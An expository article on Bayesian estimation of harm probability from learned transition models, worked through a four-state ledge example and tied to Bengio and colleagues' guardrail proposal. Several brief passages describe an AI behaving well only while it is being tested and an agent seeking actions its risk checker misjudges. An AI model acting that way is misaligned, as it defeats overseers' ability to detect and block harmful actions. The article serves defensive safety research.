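# Estimating the Probability of Harm from Learned Transition Models in a Fully Observed Markov Decision Process

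## What does the model consist of, and what is it for?

Harm estimation with learned transition models estimates the probability that an action will cause harm before an agent takes it. The agent can see its current situation but is uncertain how the world will respond. A learner therefore keeps a record of past steps, weighs possible models of how the world responds against that record, and uses each model to compute the probability that the action ends in harm. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) presents this method as a small illustration within a larger proposal, in which an AI system's actions must pass a numerical risk check before they take effect.

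The model is meant to address a gap in ordinary safety testing. Bengio's *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail* describes current safety evaluations as spot checks. They can reveal bad behaviour, but finding none is much less informative, because conditions in use may differ from those of the test, attackers may try things the testers never thought of, and an AI system might recognise the test and behave well only while it lasts. Bengio proposes instead to estimate the risk of each case as it comes up and reject those that look too dangerous. This check doesn't have to cover every situation in advance, but it has to work quickly and reliably on each case.

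### The world and the record

The model represents the world as a Markov decision process (MDP), a framework for sequential decisions that dates from the 1950s. An MDP has a set of states, a set of actions and, for every state and action, a probability for each possible next state. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (Ghavamzadeh, Mannor and colleagues, 2015) also includes a distribution over starting states and a random reward for each action in its definition. The reward is central to an agent's choice of action but hardly matters when estimating the probability of harm.

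A simple example is a world with four states: Start, Ledge, Goal and Fall. The agent has one action at Start, "go", and one action on Ledge, "cross".

| State | Action | Next state | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | go | Goal | 0.8 |
| Start | go | Ledge | 0.2 |
| Ledge | cross | Fall | p |
| Ledge | cross | Start | 1 − p |

Goal and Fall end the run, and Fall is the only harmful state. The learner knows the figures 0.8 and 0.2 but not p. With a number in place of p, the table is a transition model, which gives the probability of each next state for every state and action. In larger worlds, a function has to replace the table, but it gives the same kind of probabilities.

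"Markov" means we assume that the chance of each next state depends only on the current state and the chosen action, so p is the same on the tenth crossing as on the first. If the ledge crumbled a little under every crossing, the table would be wrong unless the state included the amount of wear. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, points out that this kind of fix is always available, since a state can in principle include the whole past.

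The world is also fully observed, which means that the learner sees the true state at every step. Murphy treats the MDP as the special case of a partially observable problem in which the observation reveals the state. By contrast, an agent in a maze that sees only the corridor in front of it may not know where it is, because several places may look alike. In the example, an agent on Ledge knows that it is on Ledge, and after a crossing the learner sees whether the agent ended up at Start or at Fall. The learner never sees p itself, so it is still uncertain about the transition probabilities.

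Each observed step is a transition z = (s, a, s'), which consists of a state, an action and the next state. Murphy's version also includes the reward. A safe crossing is the transition (Ledge, cross, Start). The dataset D is the collection of transitions observed so far. A run from Start to Ledge, back to Start and then to Goal adds three transitions to D, and its probability according to the table is 0.2 × (1 − p) × 0.8. At each step, Murphy's general formula also includes the probability of the chosen action under the behaviour policy, which is the rule that selected actions during data collection. This factor is always 1 here because no state offers a choice.

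### Rival theories and Bayes' rule

A theory, written τ, is a complete hypothesis about what generates the data. In Bengio and colleagues' illustration, a theory consists of a transition model and an account of how the agent visits states and chooses actions. In the four-state world, the theories differ only in their value of p. One theory might have p = 0.1 and another p = 0.5.

Bayes' rule tells the learner how to divide its belief among them. Before any data, each theory has a prior probability P(τ). Each theory also gives the data some probability, P(D | τ), its likelihood. The posterior, which is the probability of the theory once the data are in, is proportional to the product of the two:

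P(τ | D) ∝ P(τ) × P(D | τ)

The learner computes this product for every theory and then divides each by their sum, so that the results add up to 1. Suppose the two theories just mentioned start at 0.5 each, and the learner sees a single safe crossing. That outcome has probability 0.9 under the theory with p = 0.1 and 0.5 under the theory with p = 0.5, so the posteriors are about 0.64 and 0.36. If the crossing had ended in Fall, they would have been about 0.17 and 0.83. No single observation rules out either theory, because both outcomes are possible under both. Each observation shifts probability towards the theory under which the outcome was more likely, and the shift is larger when the outcome's probability differs more between the theories.

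The true theory, τ*, is the one that generates the data. Bengio and colleagues assume that τ* is among the candidates and has a prior above zero, a condition known as realisability. This assumption can fail even when only one number is unknown. For example, if the real value of p is 0.3 and the only candidate values are 0.1 and 0.5, then τ* is not among the candidates.

The paper's introduction illustrates the reason for keeping many theories with a committee of wise people whose views of the world all fit the evidence equally well. One of them is right, but nobody knows which. A vote on whether some action is dangerous will go wrong whenever the right member is in the minority. Weighting the votes by posterior probability helps when some members' views fit the evidence better than others', but a correct warning can still be outvoted. The paper's safety bounds come from a more cautious procedure,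 which uses the theory that gives the highest probability of harm among those that remain plausible.

### Harm and the guardrail

The harm variable, H, equals 1 when harm occurs and 0 otherwise. In the MDP illustration, harm depends only on the state the agent arrives in, so H can be defined by labeling each state, with 1 for Fall and 0 for the other three. The harm probability is the probability, under a given theory, that H = 1 for an action considered in a given state.

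For "cross" on Ledge, the harm probability is p. For "go" at Start, it is zero over a single step, which is correct but a little misleading because "go" may put the agent on the ledge. A harm probability therefore needs a horizon, the number of future steps over which harm counts.

The paper's symbols fit the example as follows.

| Symbol | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| z | an observation, here one transition (s, a, s') | (Ledge, cross, Start) |
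| D | the dataset of transitions observed so far | every "go" and "cross" on record, with its outcome |
| τ | a theory | the table above with, say, p = 0.1 |
| τ* | the true theory | the same table with the real value of p |
| x = (s, a) | the context: a state and an action under consideration there | (Ledge, cross) |
| H | the harm variable | 1 if the agent lands in Fall, otherwise 0 |

The context x is a transition with its last entry missing, because the question comes up before the agent has moved. The paper sometimes writes the harm variable as Y.

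A guardrail is a check that rejects an action when its estimated harm probability exceeds a threshold C. If C is 0.05, an agent on Ledge may cross only when the estimate of p is 0.05 or lower. Crossing is the only action on Ledge, so a rejection leaves the agent with no available action. In their experiments, Bengio and colleagues end the run when this happens. They also compare several ways of producing the estimate, because the guardrail needs a single estimate and theories can disagree about p.

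### Where the construction comes from

Bengio and colleagues present the MDP version as "a possible interpretation" of a more general framework, for what they call the simple case. The framework does not assume that the agent sees a Markovian state, and an observation can be almost any kind of data. In the more general of the paper's two settings, a theory is a probability distribution over infinite sequences of observations, each of which may depend on everything before it. The harm probability can be any function of the theory, the context and the data. The general results therefore cover worlds with hidden states, though the calculations become much heavier. Bengio and colleagues published the final version in July 2025, in the proceedings of the Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence. Its experiments use a ten-armed "exploding bandit", a slot-machine problem in which each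 arm's payoff is unknown, so they don't test a learned table of transitions like the one above.

The framework belongs to a research programme called "guaranteed safe AI". *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) defines this as a family of approaches that give an AI system a quantitative safety guarantee built from three components. A world model describes how the system's outputs affect the world. A safety specification states mathematically which effects are acceptable. A verifier establishes, by a proof or a bound on probability, how far the system meets the specification relative to the world model.

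The example contains all three. The world model is the set of theories about p with their posterior probabilities, since Dalrymple and colleagues explicitly allow a distribution over models. The specification is the label on Fall and the tolerated risk C. The verifier is the arithmetic that produces a harm estimate and compares it with C. Bengio and colleagues concentrate on the verifier and take a definition of harm as given.

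That division of labour is reasonable, but it leaves much of the difficulty outside the calculation. Dalrymple and colleagues want the world model to cover every future effect that bears on the specification, and ideally they want society to decide the acceptable level of risk through collective deliberation. The four-state world is built to meet the coverage requirement, since its table lists every route to the only harm, but nobody has such a table for a hospital or a power grid. Dalrymple and colleagues also rank ways of building world models from 0 to 5 by how much safety each would bring if it worked. They give Bayesian inference over learned theories a 2, or a 4 if the resulting model passes additional checks.

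### Who does the learning

The learner can be the acting agent itself or a separate system. In the bandit experiments, the acting agent keeps its own posterior and chooses actions that look rewarding under it, and a guardrail screens them at every step. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes a separate system, in which one AI, "A", estimates the risk of actions proposed by another AI, "B", and rejects those above a threshold.

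A posterior depends on the prior, the theories and the data, and a harm probability depends on a theory and a context. Neither depends on which system calculates it, so if A and B start from the same prior and see the same transitions, they reach the same estimate for "cross".

The difference is in how far one can trust the calculations. Real systems will approximate the posterior with neural networks, which make mistakes, and an agent might learn to propose the actions whose risk the network underestimates. Bengio and colleagues list this as an open problem. A separate checker, A, does not remove that danger, since the agent, B, can still search for actions that A misjudges, but it does allow developers to train A without rewarding it for B's success.

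Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) take this second route in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. Their Predictor approximates a Bayesian posterior over statements about the world, and its training never rewards it for the effects of its predictions. Used as a guardrail, it blocks an output when it predicts that releasing it would be riskier than abstaining by more than a set margin. The argument is theoretical. It gives requirements for some parts of the system, such as the step that turns raw text into evidence, but not a way to build them. It also measures safety against the posterior, which may miss a hazard that the data don't reveal.

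### Two older traditions

The guardrail combines Bayesian reinforcement learning and probabilistic model checking, which both existed long before anyone proposed using them to guard against harm from AI. Bayesian reinforcement learning, which Ghavamzadeh and colleagues trace back to work on "dual control" in the early 1960s, puts a prior over the unknown probabilities of an MDP and updates it as the agent acts. According to *Probabilistic Model Checking* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2025), model checking of this kind began in the 1980s with algorithms that compute the probability that a random system satisfies a formally stated property. A typical property, from *Safety-Aware Apprenticeship Learning* (2017), is that the agent has less than a 5% chance of reaching an unsafe area within ten steps. Classical model checking starts from known transition probabilities, while in Bayesian reinforcement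 learning the agent learns them and mostly uses its beliefs to seek reward. The guardrail estimates the probability that a property like this holds while the agent is still learning the transition probabilities.

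## How do observed transitions change belief in a transition model?

Bayes' rule uses the record D only through its likelihood, P(D | τ). For a single crossing of the ledge, the likelihood is 1 − p or p, depending on the outcome. The likelihood of a longer record is a product with one factor for each chance event.

### The probability of a run

A run, also called a trajectory or a rollout, begins in some state s₀. The agent takes action a₀, the world moves to s₁, the agent takes a₁, and so on. The probability of a run combines the start distribution, μ, the behaviour policy, π, and the transition model, which in the simplest case is the only part that differs between theories. Han, He and Liu (2026), in *Robust Bayesian Dynamic Programming for On-policy Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, build the probability of a trajectory from the same ingredients:

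P(run | τ) = μ(s₀) × π(a₀ | s₀) × P(s₁ | s₀, a₀, τ) × π(a₁ | s₁) × P(s₂ | s₁, a₁, τ) × …

By the Markov assumption, the transition factors involve no earlier history. If the record holds several runs, the learner multiplies their probabilities together.

Bayes' rule then compares the theories. Write K for μ and all the π factors multiplied together, and T(τ) for the product of the transition probabilities. The posterior is

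P(τ | D) = P(τ) × K × T(τ) ÷ [sum over all theories τ' of P(τ') × K × T(τ')]

K appears in every term of the numerator and denominator, so it cancels. The learner can find the posterior without knowing how the agent chose its actions, as long as the behaviour policy is the same under every theory.

T(τ) also simplifies to a product that depends only on transition counts. Let N(s, a, s') be the number of times that action a in state s led to s'. A transition that occurs five times contributes its probability five times, so T(τ) is the product, over all triples, of P(s' | s, a, τ) to the power N(s, a, s'). The learner therefore needs to keep only these counts, and the order of the transitions doesn't affect the posterior. *Safeguarded Progress in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a paper on safe exploration, likewise bases the agent's belief about the transition probabilities on its prior and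 the transition counts.

K also cancels when the policy changes during data collection. In the exploding-bandit experiments of Bengio and colleagues, the agent picks arms according to its own posterior, which shifts after every reward. That posterior is computed from the past record, so given the same record, the agent picks each arm with the same probability whichever theory is true. The rule for ending data collection cancels for a similar reason. Ten safe crossings followed by a fall support the same conclusions about p whether the experimenter planned eleven crossings or planned to stop at the first fall.

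The cancellation fails when the person choosing the actions knows something about the world that the learner doesn't. Suppose the ledge offered a second action, "wait", and the record came from a local guide who knows p. The guide crosses nine times in ten if p is 0.01 but only one time in ten if p is 0.5. A single "wait" then has probability 0.1 if p is 0.01 and 0.9 if p is 0.5, so it multiplies the odds in favor of 0.5 by nine, even though no crossing was observed. A learner that dropped the π factors would lose this evidence.

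### Ten safe crossings

The learner considers three theories about the ledge: A, with p = 0.01; B, with p = 0.10; and C, with p = 0.50. (Theory C is unrelated to the threshold C.) Each has a prior of one third. The learner then sees ten crossings, all safe.

A record like this would take about forty runs to collect, because four in five visits to Start lead straight to Goal. A typical record contains fifty uses of "go", forty ending at Goal and ten on the ledge, followed by the ten crossings. Its likelihood is 0.8⁴⁰ × 0.2¹⁰ × (1 − p)¹⁰. Even under theory A this is only about one in 80 billion, but that is no evidence against theory A, because any long record is improbable in its exact details. The factors for "go" are the same under all three theories, so they cancel along with K.

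That leaves (1 − p)¹⁰, which is 0.904 under theory A, 0.349 under theory B and 0.00098 under theory C. Dividing each by their sum, 1.254, gives posteriors of about 0.721, 0.278 and 0.001. The learner would have reached the same posteriors by updating after every crossing, using each posterior as the prior for the next step.

| Crossings so far | Theory A (p = 0.01) | Theory B (p = 0.10) | Theory C (p = 0.50) |
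|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| 1 safe | 0.414 | 0.377 | 0.209 |
| 5 safe | 0.605 | 0.375 | 0.020 |
| 10 safe | 0.721 | 0.278 | 0.001 |
| 10 safe, 1 fall | 0.204 | 0.785 | 0.011 |

Each safe crossing multiplies the odds of theory A over theory C by 0.99/0.5, or 1.98, but the odds of A over theory B by only 0.99/0.9, or 1.1. Ten safe crossings are strong evidence that the ledge doesn't kill half the climbers who cross it, but weak evidence about whether it kills one in ten or one in a hundred. Someone who began by thinking B nine times as likely as A would still favour B after all ten.

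A fall is far more informative than a safe crossing. It multiplies the odds of B over A by ten, and the learner would need about 24 more safe crossings to undo that. This matters for a guardrail because the harm itself is the best evidence for distinguishing a small risk from a tolerable one.

### Runs in order and random draws

Bengio and colleagues prove results for two kinds of data. One is a rollout, in which each transition begins in the state where the previous one ended. The other is a set of independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.) transitions, each drawn from the same fixed distribution.

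Transitions in a rollout don't meet the i.i.d. condition, because where a transition begins depends on the one before it. In the four-state world, one visit to Start in five leads to Ledge, so a transition drawn at random from a large pool of runs begins at Start with probability 5/6 and on Ledge with probability 1/6. Within a rollout, the probability of beginning on Ledge is 0 for the transition after a safe crossing and 1 for the transition after a move onto Ledge.

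Independent draws require collecting many rollouts under one fixed policy, pooling their transitions and sampling from the pool at random. Transitions sampled at random from a single rollout are still dependent, because they all depend on what happened in that rollout. In the example, most rollouts never reach the ledge, so they contain no crossings to sample.

Random draws also demand more of a theory. In a rollout the learner already knows which state the next transition starts from. In a random draw the starting state is part of what chance decides, so a theory has to give it a probability. The probability of a drawn transition is

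P(z | τ) = d(s | τ) × π(a | s) × P(s' | s, a, τ)

where d, the visit distribution, is the share of all transitions that begin in state s. This is why a theory in the paper's illustration includes an account of how the agent visits states. The visit distribution depends on the policy, and it usually depends on the transition probabilities too, in which case the visits themselves become evidence.

Suppose a safe crossing leads to a new state, Far side, from which the only available action, "descend", always returns the agent to Start. The transition (Far side, descend, Start) doesn't involve p. In a rollout, it has probability 1 under every theory once the agent is on the far side, so it doesn't change the posterior. A random draw produces this transition with probability 0.142 under theory A but 0.077 under theory C, because agents get across more often when the ledge is safer. Drawing it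 therefore favours A over C by a factor of about 1.8. This doesn't double count the crossing that brought the agent to the far side, because that crossing was already used to update the posterior in the rollout but not in the random draw.

In the original four-state world, the visit shares are 5/6 and 1/6 for every value of p, so the visit distribution cancels out of the posterior and the posteriors in the table hold for both kinds of data. This cancellation is peculiar to such a small example.

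There is little doubt that non-i.i.d. data is more realistic, because an agent that learns keeps changing its policy, so its visits follow no fixed distribution. For this reason, Bengio and colleagues treat their own bandit experiments as non-i.i.d. They call the i.i.d. assumption unrealistic, although it gives them tighter bounds.

Wang and Zhou (2025), in *Online Bayesian Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, use a weaker assumption that falls between the two. They treat the outcomes of each state-action pair as i.i.d. and let the number of observations differ from pair to pair, so their theory doesn't need a visit distribution. For their results about large datasets, they do assume that each pair's share of the observations converges to a positive value if their policy uses that pair, which rules out a policy that stops visiting a state.

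### What the paper's later version adds

In the paper's first preprint version, an observation in the MDP illustration is the triple z = (s, a, s'). The third version adds the reward r and introduces the behaviour policy.

A transition table gives the probability of s' given s and a, but the i.i.d. setting requires the probability of the whole triple (s, a, s'). The behaviour policy supplies the probability of a given s. Together with the start distribution and the transition table, it also determines how often each state is visited, so the visit distribution doesn't need a separate assumption.

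Rewards are also evidence if the theories predict different rewards for the same transition. They can then help distinguish theories faster, or distinguish theories that the states alone could not. If the reward depends on s, a and s' in the same way under every theory, it cancels like the other shared factors. Suppose a slow crossing earns less, and loose rock makes crossings both slower and more dangerous. The probability that a safe crossing is slow might be 0.1 under theory A and 0.6 under theory C. A safe but slow crossing then has probability 0.99 × 0.1 = 0.099 under theory A and 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30 under theory C, so observing one roughly triples the odds of theory C, the more dangerous theory, relative to theory A. Near misses can therefore be evidence of danger, but only if the theories already link the two.

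The reward also makes the illustration more like the experiments. In the exploding bandit, each observation consists of an arm and its reward. The state never changes between pulls, so the reward is the only evidence. Harm occurs when the reward exceeds a limit.

The later version also handles duplicate theories differently. In the non-i.i.d. setting, the first version allows a "multiset" of theories, a list that can contain the same distribution more than once. The later version numbers the entries and puts the prior on the numbers. Duplicates arise in the bandit, where each of 1,024 possible vectors of hidden weights is a theory, and different vectors can imply the same rewards for all ten arms. Identical theories always have the same likelihood, so the ratio of their posteriors always equals the ratio of their priors.

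### Belief over every value of p

A prior on only three values of p represents ignorance about p poorly, because realisability fails unless the true value is one of the three. Bayesian reinforcement learning usually avoids this problem by spreading the prior over every possible value.

For a world with finitely many states, the standard choice is a Dirichlet distribution for each state-action pair. Suppose an action in some state has k possible next states, with unknown probabilities θ₁, …, θₖ that add up to 1. A Dirichlet distribution has a positive parameter φ for each of them, and its density is proportional to

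θ₁^(φ₁ − 1) × θ₂^(φ₂ − 1) × … × θₖ^(φₖ − 1)

The likelihood of the observed transitions has the same form, a product of each θ raised to the power of its count N. Multiplying the prior by the likelihood adds the exponents, so the posterior is also a Dirichlet distribution, with parameters φ₁ + N₁, …, φₖ + Nₖ. Statisticians call a prior with this property conjugate. Each transition therefore updates the belief by adding one to the parameter for the state that came up. *Tree Exploration for Bayesian RL Exploration* (2009) stores the belief as a single matrix of state-action-state counts, with the prior as its value at time zero.

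The posterior mean, which is the average probability of a next state over all the transition models still in play, is equally simple. It is that state's parameter divided by the sum of the parameters:

mean of θ for s' = φ(s') ÷ (φ₁ + … + φₖ)

Taking "cross" on Ledge leads to either Fall or Start. With parameters (1, 1), every value of p is equally likely at first, and the mean of p is 0.5. Ten safe crossings change the parameters to (1, 11), and the mean drops to 1/12, or 0.083. If the next crossing ends in a fall, the parameters become (2, 11) and the mean rises to 2/13, or 0.154.

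The mean does not show how spread out the belief still is. After ten safe crossings from this prior, the probability that p is above 0.1 is 0.9¹¹, or 0.31. The mean falls to 0.05 after 18 safe crossings, but the learner needs 58 to be 95% sure that p is below 0.05.

### Prior counts

The starting parameters act as counts of imaginary observations. *Model-Based Bayesian Reinforcement Learning in Large Structured Domains* (2012) recommends them as a flexible way to include existing knowledge. Their ratio gives the initial estimate of p, and the larger their total, the less each real observation changes that estimate. Here are three priors for the ledge, with the parameter for Fall first.

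| Prior counts (Fall, Start) | Mean of p at first | After ten safe crossings | After ten safe crossings and a fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 0.500 | 0.083 | 0.154 |
| 1, 99 | 0.010 | 0.009 | 0.018 |
| 0.1, 0.9 | 0.100 | 0.009 | 0.092 |

After ten safe crossings, the priors (1, 99) and (0.1, 0.9) give the same mean, 1/110. One fall then about doubles the estimate under the first prior and multiplies it by about ten under the second. The prior (1, 99) counts as much as a hundred observed crossings, so it suits a ledge for which the learner has good outside evidence, such as years of accident records. Without such evidence, the prior is too strong, and the harm estimates will stay low until several people have fallen.

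Wang and Zhou set every prior count to 1 and call this prior uninformative. The choice hardly affects their results, which concern large amounts of data, and they note that any positive prior would do. But it can matter a great deal for a guardrail, which has to produce estimates from the first step.

Suppose the ledge belongs to a world of 1,000 states, only one of them harmful, and the learner doesn't know which states a crossing can lead to. A prior count of 1 for every state gives an untried crossing a harm probability of 0.001. If Fall and Start are the only possible outcomes, a count of 1 for each gives 0.5. Both priors are meant to assume nothing, but their harm probabilities differ by a factor of 500, only because the first splits the harmless outcomes into more states. If half of the 1,000 states were harmful, the larger world would also give 0.5. A designer who uses such a prior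 therefore makes a judgement about danger by choosing how to divide up the states.

Large state spaces also slow learning. With 1,000 possible next states and a count of 1 for each, ten safe crossings raise the mean probability of landing at Start only to 11/1,010, about 0.011. The mean reaches 0.9 after 8,990 crossings that all end at Start. *Model-Based Bayesian Exploration* (2013) notes that in most problems an action has only a few possible results, but learning that the other states are very unlikely can take many examples with a Dirichlet prior. The paper therefore allows a "sparse-multinomial" prior as an alternative.

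The same paper assumes that the priors for different state-action pairs are independent. Belief about each pair can then be updated separately, which keeps the arithmetic easy. But evidence about one pair never changes belief about another, so belief about an untried pair stays at its prior. For example, a thousand safe crossings of one ledge would not change the estimated risk of crossing the ledge next to it, even if both are made of the same rock.

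If designers have reason to think that two pairs behave alike, they can make them share parameters, which is called parameter tying. Crossings of either ledge then count as evidence about both. Ghavamzadeh and colleagues report that one planning method used structural assumptions of this sort to handle problems with up to 10¹⁶ states. If the tie is false, safe crossings of a solid ledge can make a weak one seem safer than it is. The theories in the exploding bandit are tied in a similar way, because a single hidden vector sets the average reward of all ten arms, so pulling one arm gives evidence about the other arms.

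The safety theorems require a countable list of theories with a positive prior on the true one, so they don't apply directly to the Dirichlet prior. That prior spreads belief over a continuum, which gives every single value of p a probability of zero. Restricting p to a fine grid, such as the multiples of 0.001 between 0 and 1, makes the list countable, but p must then be rounded to a grid value.

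### The Bayes-adaptive MDP

A learner that only watches just needs to update its counts, but an agent that plans ahead must also account for what it will learn along the way. *Optimal learning* (Duff, 2002) solves this problem in principle by making the belief part of the state. The result is a Bayes-adaptive MDP, where each state, called a hyperstate, is a pair (s, φ) of the ordinary state and the current counts. *Bridging Impulse Control of Piecewise Deterministic Markov Processes and Markov Decision Processes* (2025) describes the counts as a memory of past experience.

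In a transition between hyperstates, the next ordinary state is drawn with its posterior mean probability, and the matching count then increases by one. The old counts and the observed transition fully determine the new counts. The probability of the next hyperstate therefore depends only on the current hyperstate and the action, so the enlarged model is also an MDP, and all of its transition probabilities are known. The uncertainty about p remains, but it is now represented by the counts.

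On the ledge with counts (1, 1), a crossing leads to Fall with counts (2, 1) or to Start with counts (1, 2), each with probability 1/2. If the agent survives, its next crossing is safe with probability 2/3, the one after that with probability 3/4, and so on. The probability that ten crossings in a row are safe is

1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × … × 10/11 = 1/11

A planner that froze p at its mean of 0.5 would get 1/1,024, which is far too low for this prior because it leaves out the real possibility that the ledge is safe, which would make long runs of safe crossings common. The same problem arises in harm estimates over more than one step, because multiplying an average probability by itself is not the same as averaging over theories that each have a fixed p.

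Planning in the enlarged model automatically balances reward against information. The best policy may take an action with a poor immediate return if its outcome would improve later decisions. Ghavamzadeh and colleagues call such a policy Bayes-optimal. *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search* (2012) notes that, on average, it can't do better in the real world than a policy designed with full knowledge of the transition probabilities. It matches that policy if, for instance, the prior already puts all its probability on the true model. A Bayes-optimal policy is also optimal only relative to its prior and reward function. If the reward function gives a fall only a small penalty, a Bayes-optimal agent may well cross the ledge to find out how dangerous it is.

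If any state can follow any other, the survey's count of reachable hyperstates grows as |S|ᵗ, where |S| is the number of states and t the number of steps. Four states and ten steps already give about a million. Different histories can end in the same counts, which reduces the number when little is unknown. For example, ten crossings of the ledge have only eleven possible tallies of falls and safe crossings. Exact planning is infeasible in larger problems, so Duff used simulation and approximate functions instead.

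A later algorithm, Bayes-adaptive Monte Carlo planning (BAMCP), draws one complete transition model from the posterior at the start of each simulation and keeps it fixed throughout. Over many simulations, the draws reproduce the agent's uncertainty, so BAMCP doesn't need to update counts during a simulation.

A guardrail doesn't need most of this machinery, because it doesn't look for the best policy. It only computes a harm probability from the current hyperstate and a proposed action. Because this probability depends on the counts, the guardrail's decision about the same action can change. With a prior of (1, 1), a threshold of 0.05 and the posterior mean as the estimate, the guardrail rejects "cross" after 17 safe crossings and allows it after 18. Those crossings have to come from outside its control, such as from an earlier dataset, since the guardrail would have blocked every one of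 them.

### Counts in current research

Count-based belief is still the usual starting point for finite worlds, and much recent work concerns how to use the posterior. *Evolving Robustness-Exploration Trade-off in Online Reinforcement Learning via Quantile Bayesian Risk MDPs* (Song, Wang and Zhou, 2026) puts an independent Dirichlet prior on every state-action pair and updates it from the transition counts, as above. The agent then plans with a chosen quantile of the posterior instead of its mean. Early on it uses a low quantile, which gives weight to models with poor outcomes. As data accumulate, the quantile rises, particularly for pairs the agent has rarely tried, so the agent goes back to explore them.

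Song and colleagues study the risk that comes from having too little data, which shrinks as the record grows. They distinguish it from the dangers in the environment itself, which are the subject of safe exploration. Both are present on the ledge, where more crossings narrow the belief about p without changing p.

Han and colleagues make the same distinction within the calculation, using an inner risk measure for the randomness of outcomes under a given transition model and an outer one for uncertainty about which model is right. Their algorithm alternates between updating the posterior and replanning, and they apply it to hedging financial options.

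In this recent work, the method most similar to the guardrail appears in a small experiment in *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications* (Hau and Abate, 2026). An agent learns to reach targets and avoid unsafe cells on a slippery 10-by-10 grid, updating a Dirichlet belief from transition counts. (In continuous worlds, where counting individual transitions is no longer feasible, the agent weighs a handful of neural networks against one another, much as the learner weighs theories A, B and C.) A "cautious" version of the agent uses the learned model to compute the probability that its preferred action leads directly to an unsafe state. If that probability exceeds a threshold, the agent takes its second choice instead.

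After 40 training episodes, the cautious agent had averaged 18.7 violations of the safety requirement, compared with 21.5 for the ordinary agent, a reduction of about 13%. The reported spread is around 2.6 for both, so the benefit is modest and not very certain. There was no benefit in the first ten episodes (8.2 violations compared with 8.1), probably because there were too few counts to estimate which moves were dangerous. The rule also covers only one step ahead and, as Hau and Abate describe it, the agent takes its second choice without checking it.

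## How is the probability of reaching a harmful state computed under one theory?

A theory fixes every transition probability, so computing an action's harm probability under that theory takes only arithmetic. The data determine how much weight to give each theory's harm probability, but in the MDP illustration they don't change that probability.

### One step ahead

Suppose the agent is in state s and considers action a. For each possible next state s', multiply the probability of landing there by the probability that s' is harmful, then add up the results:

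P(H = 1 | s, a, τ) = sum over s' of P(s' | s, a, τ) × P_harm(H = 1 | s')

The first factor comes from the theory. The second factor, the harm label of s', comes from the safety specification and is the same under every theory.

If every label is 0 or 1, harmless states add nothing to the sum, so it equals the total probability of moving into a harmful state. Under theory B, where p = 0.10, "cross" on Ledge has harm probability 0.10 × 1 + 0.90 × 0 = 0.10. If crossing could also lead to a harmful state called Stranded, with probability 0.05, the sum would be 0.15.

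Labels can also lie between 0 and 1. Suppose that 60% of falls injure the climber and 2% of arrivals back at Start involve a sprained ankle. The harm probability of crossing under theory B is then 0.10 × 0.6 + 0.90 × 0.02 = 0.078. Start contributes almost a quarter of this total despite its small label, because most crossings end there.

A graded label may also express doubt about whether a state counts as harmful at all. Bengio and colleagues suggest that a language model could generate the labels, "perhaps unreliably". Whether the label expresses chance or doubt makes no difference to the probability of harm over a single step, but it does over several. If each arrival at Start carries an independent 2% chance of a sprain, ten arrivals carry a risk of 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%. If the 2% is doubt about whether being at Start is harmful, the probability of harm is still 2% after ten arrivals.

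The paper's formula sums over the reward r as well as s', because its transitions include the reward and a theory gives the joint probability P(s', r | s, a). The harm label doesn't depend on r, so summing over all rewards leaves the probability of s' given s and a. In the earlier example of slow crossings, theory C gives probability 0.30 to a safe, slow crossing and 0.20 to a safe, fast one, so the probability of a safe crossing is 0.50. Speed doesn't affect this calculation, but it did affect the posterior, because slow crossings were evidence of loose rock.

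Summing out the reward would be a mistake if harm depended on it, as it does in the exploding bandit. There, the reward has a variance of 1 around the arm's average, and the probability of harm is the chance that the reward exceeds the limit. That chance is 0.5 for an arm whose average equals the limit and about 0.16 for an arm whose average is one unit lower.

The first factor, P(s', r | s, a), is sometimes undefined. In the i.i.d. setting, a theory is a distribution over whole transitions, so the learner has to divide the probability of the transition by the probability of (s, a) to get this factor. Bengio and colleagues note in a footnote that this works only for state-action pairs with non-zero probability under the theory. If the behaviour policy never takes some action, the division is zero by zero, and the theory gives no harm probability for that action. Storing the transition table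 itself avoids the problem, although the entries for untried actions then depend only on the prior.

### Several steps ahead

The one-step sum for "go" at Start is zero under every theory, because neither Goal nor Ledge is harmful. Counting later harm requires a rule for the agent's later actions, so let the agent follow a fixed policy π. Define h_k(s) as the probability of entering a harmful state within k steps from s. With yes-or-no labels, h_k(s) is 1 if s is already harmful, and h₀(s) is 0 for every other state. For those other states and k of at least 1,

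h_k(s) = sum over a of π(a | s) × [sum over s' of P(s' | s, a, τ) × h_{k−1}(s')]

The agent takes one step, reaches some state s', and has k − 1 steps left. By the Markov assumption, the probability of harm within those steps, h_{k−1}(s'), does not depend on how the agent reached s'. *EigenSafe* (Jang, Park and colleagues, 2025) uses the complementary recursion, which computes the probability of staying safe for a given number of steps.

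A guardrail evaluates one proposed action, so it uses only the part in square brackets, with a set to that action. When k = 1, that part equals the one-step sum, because h₀(s') is the label of s'.

In the four-state world no state offers a choice, so there is only one policy. Under theory B the recursion becomes

h_k(Start) = 0.2 × h_{k−1}(Ledge)

h_k(Ledge) = 0.1 + 0.9 × h_{k−1}(Start)

Goal adds nothing to the first line, because the run ends there safely. Starting from zero gives these values:

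| Horizon (steps) | Harm probability from Start | Harm probability from Ledge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.1000 |
| 2 | 0.0200 | 0.1000 |
| 3 | 0.0200 | 0.1180 |
| 4 | 0.0236 | 0.1180 |
| No limit | 0.0244 | 0.1220 |

The 0.02 is the probability of reaching the ledge and falling on the first crossing (0.2 × 0.1). The fourth step adds 0.0036, the probability that the agent crosses safely, returns to the ledge and falls on the second crossing. Each further round trip adds 0.18 times as much as the one before, so the total soon levels off.

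A guardrail that uses the one-step sum therefore allows "go" at any threshold. A longer horizon can change the decision. If the threshold is 0.02, a guardrail using theory B allows "go" over two steps, because the probability of harm is 0.02 and doesn't exceed the threshold, but rejects it over four.

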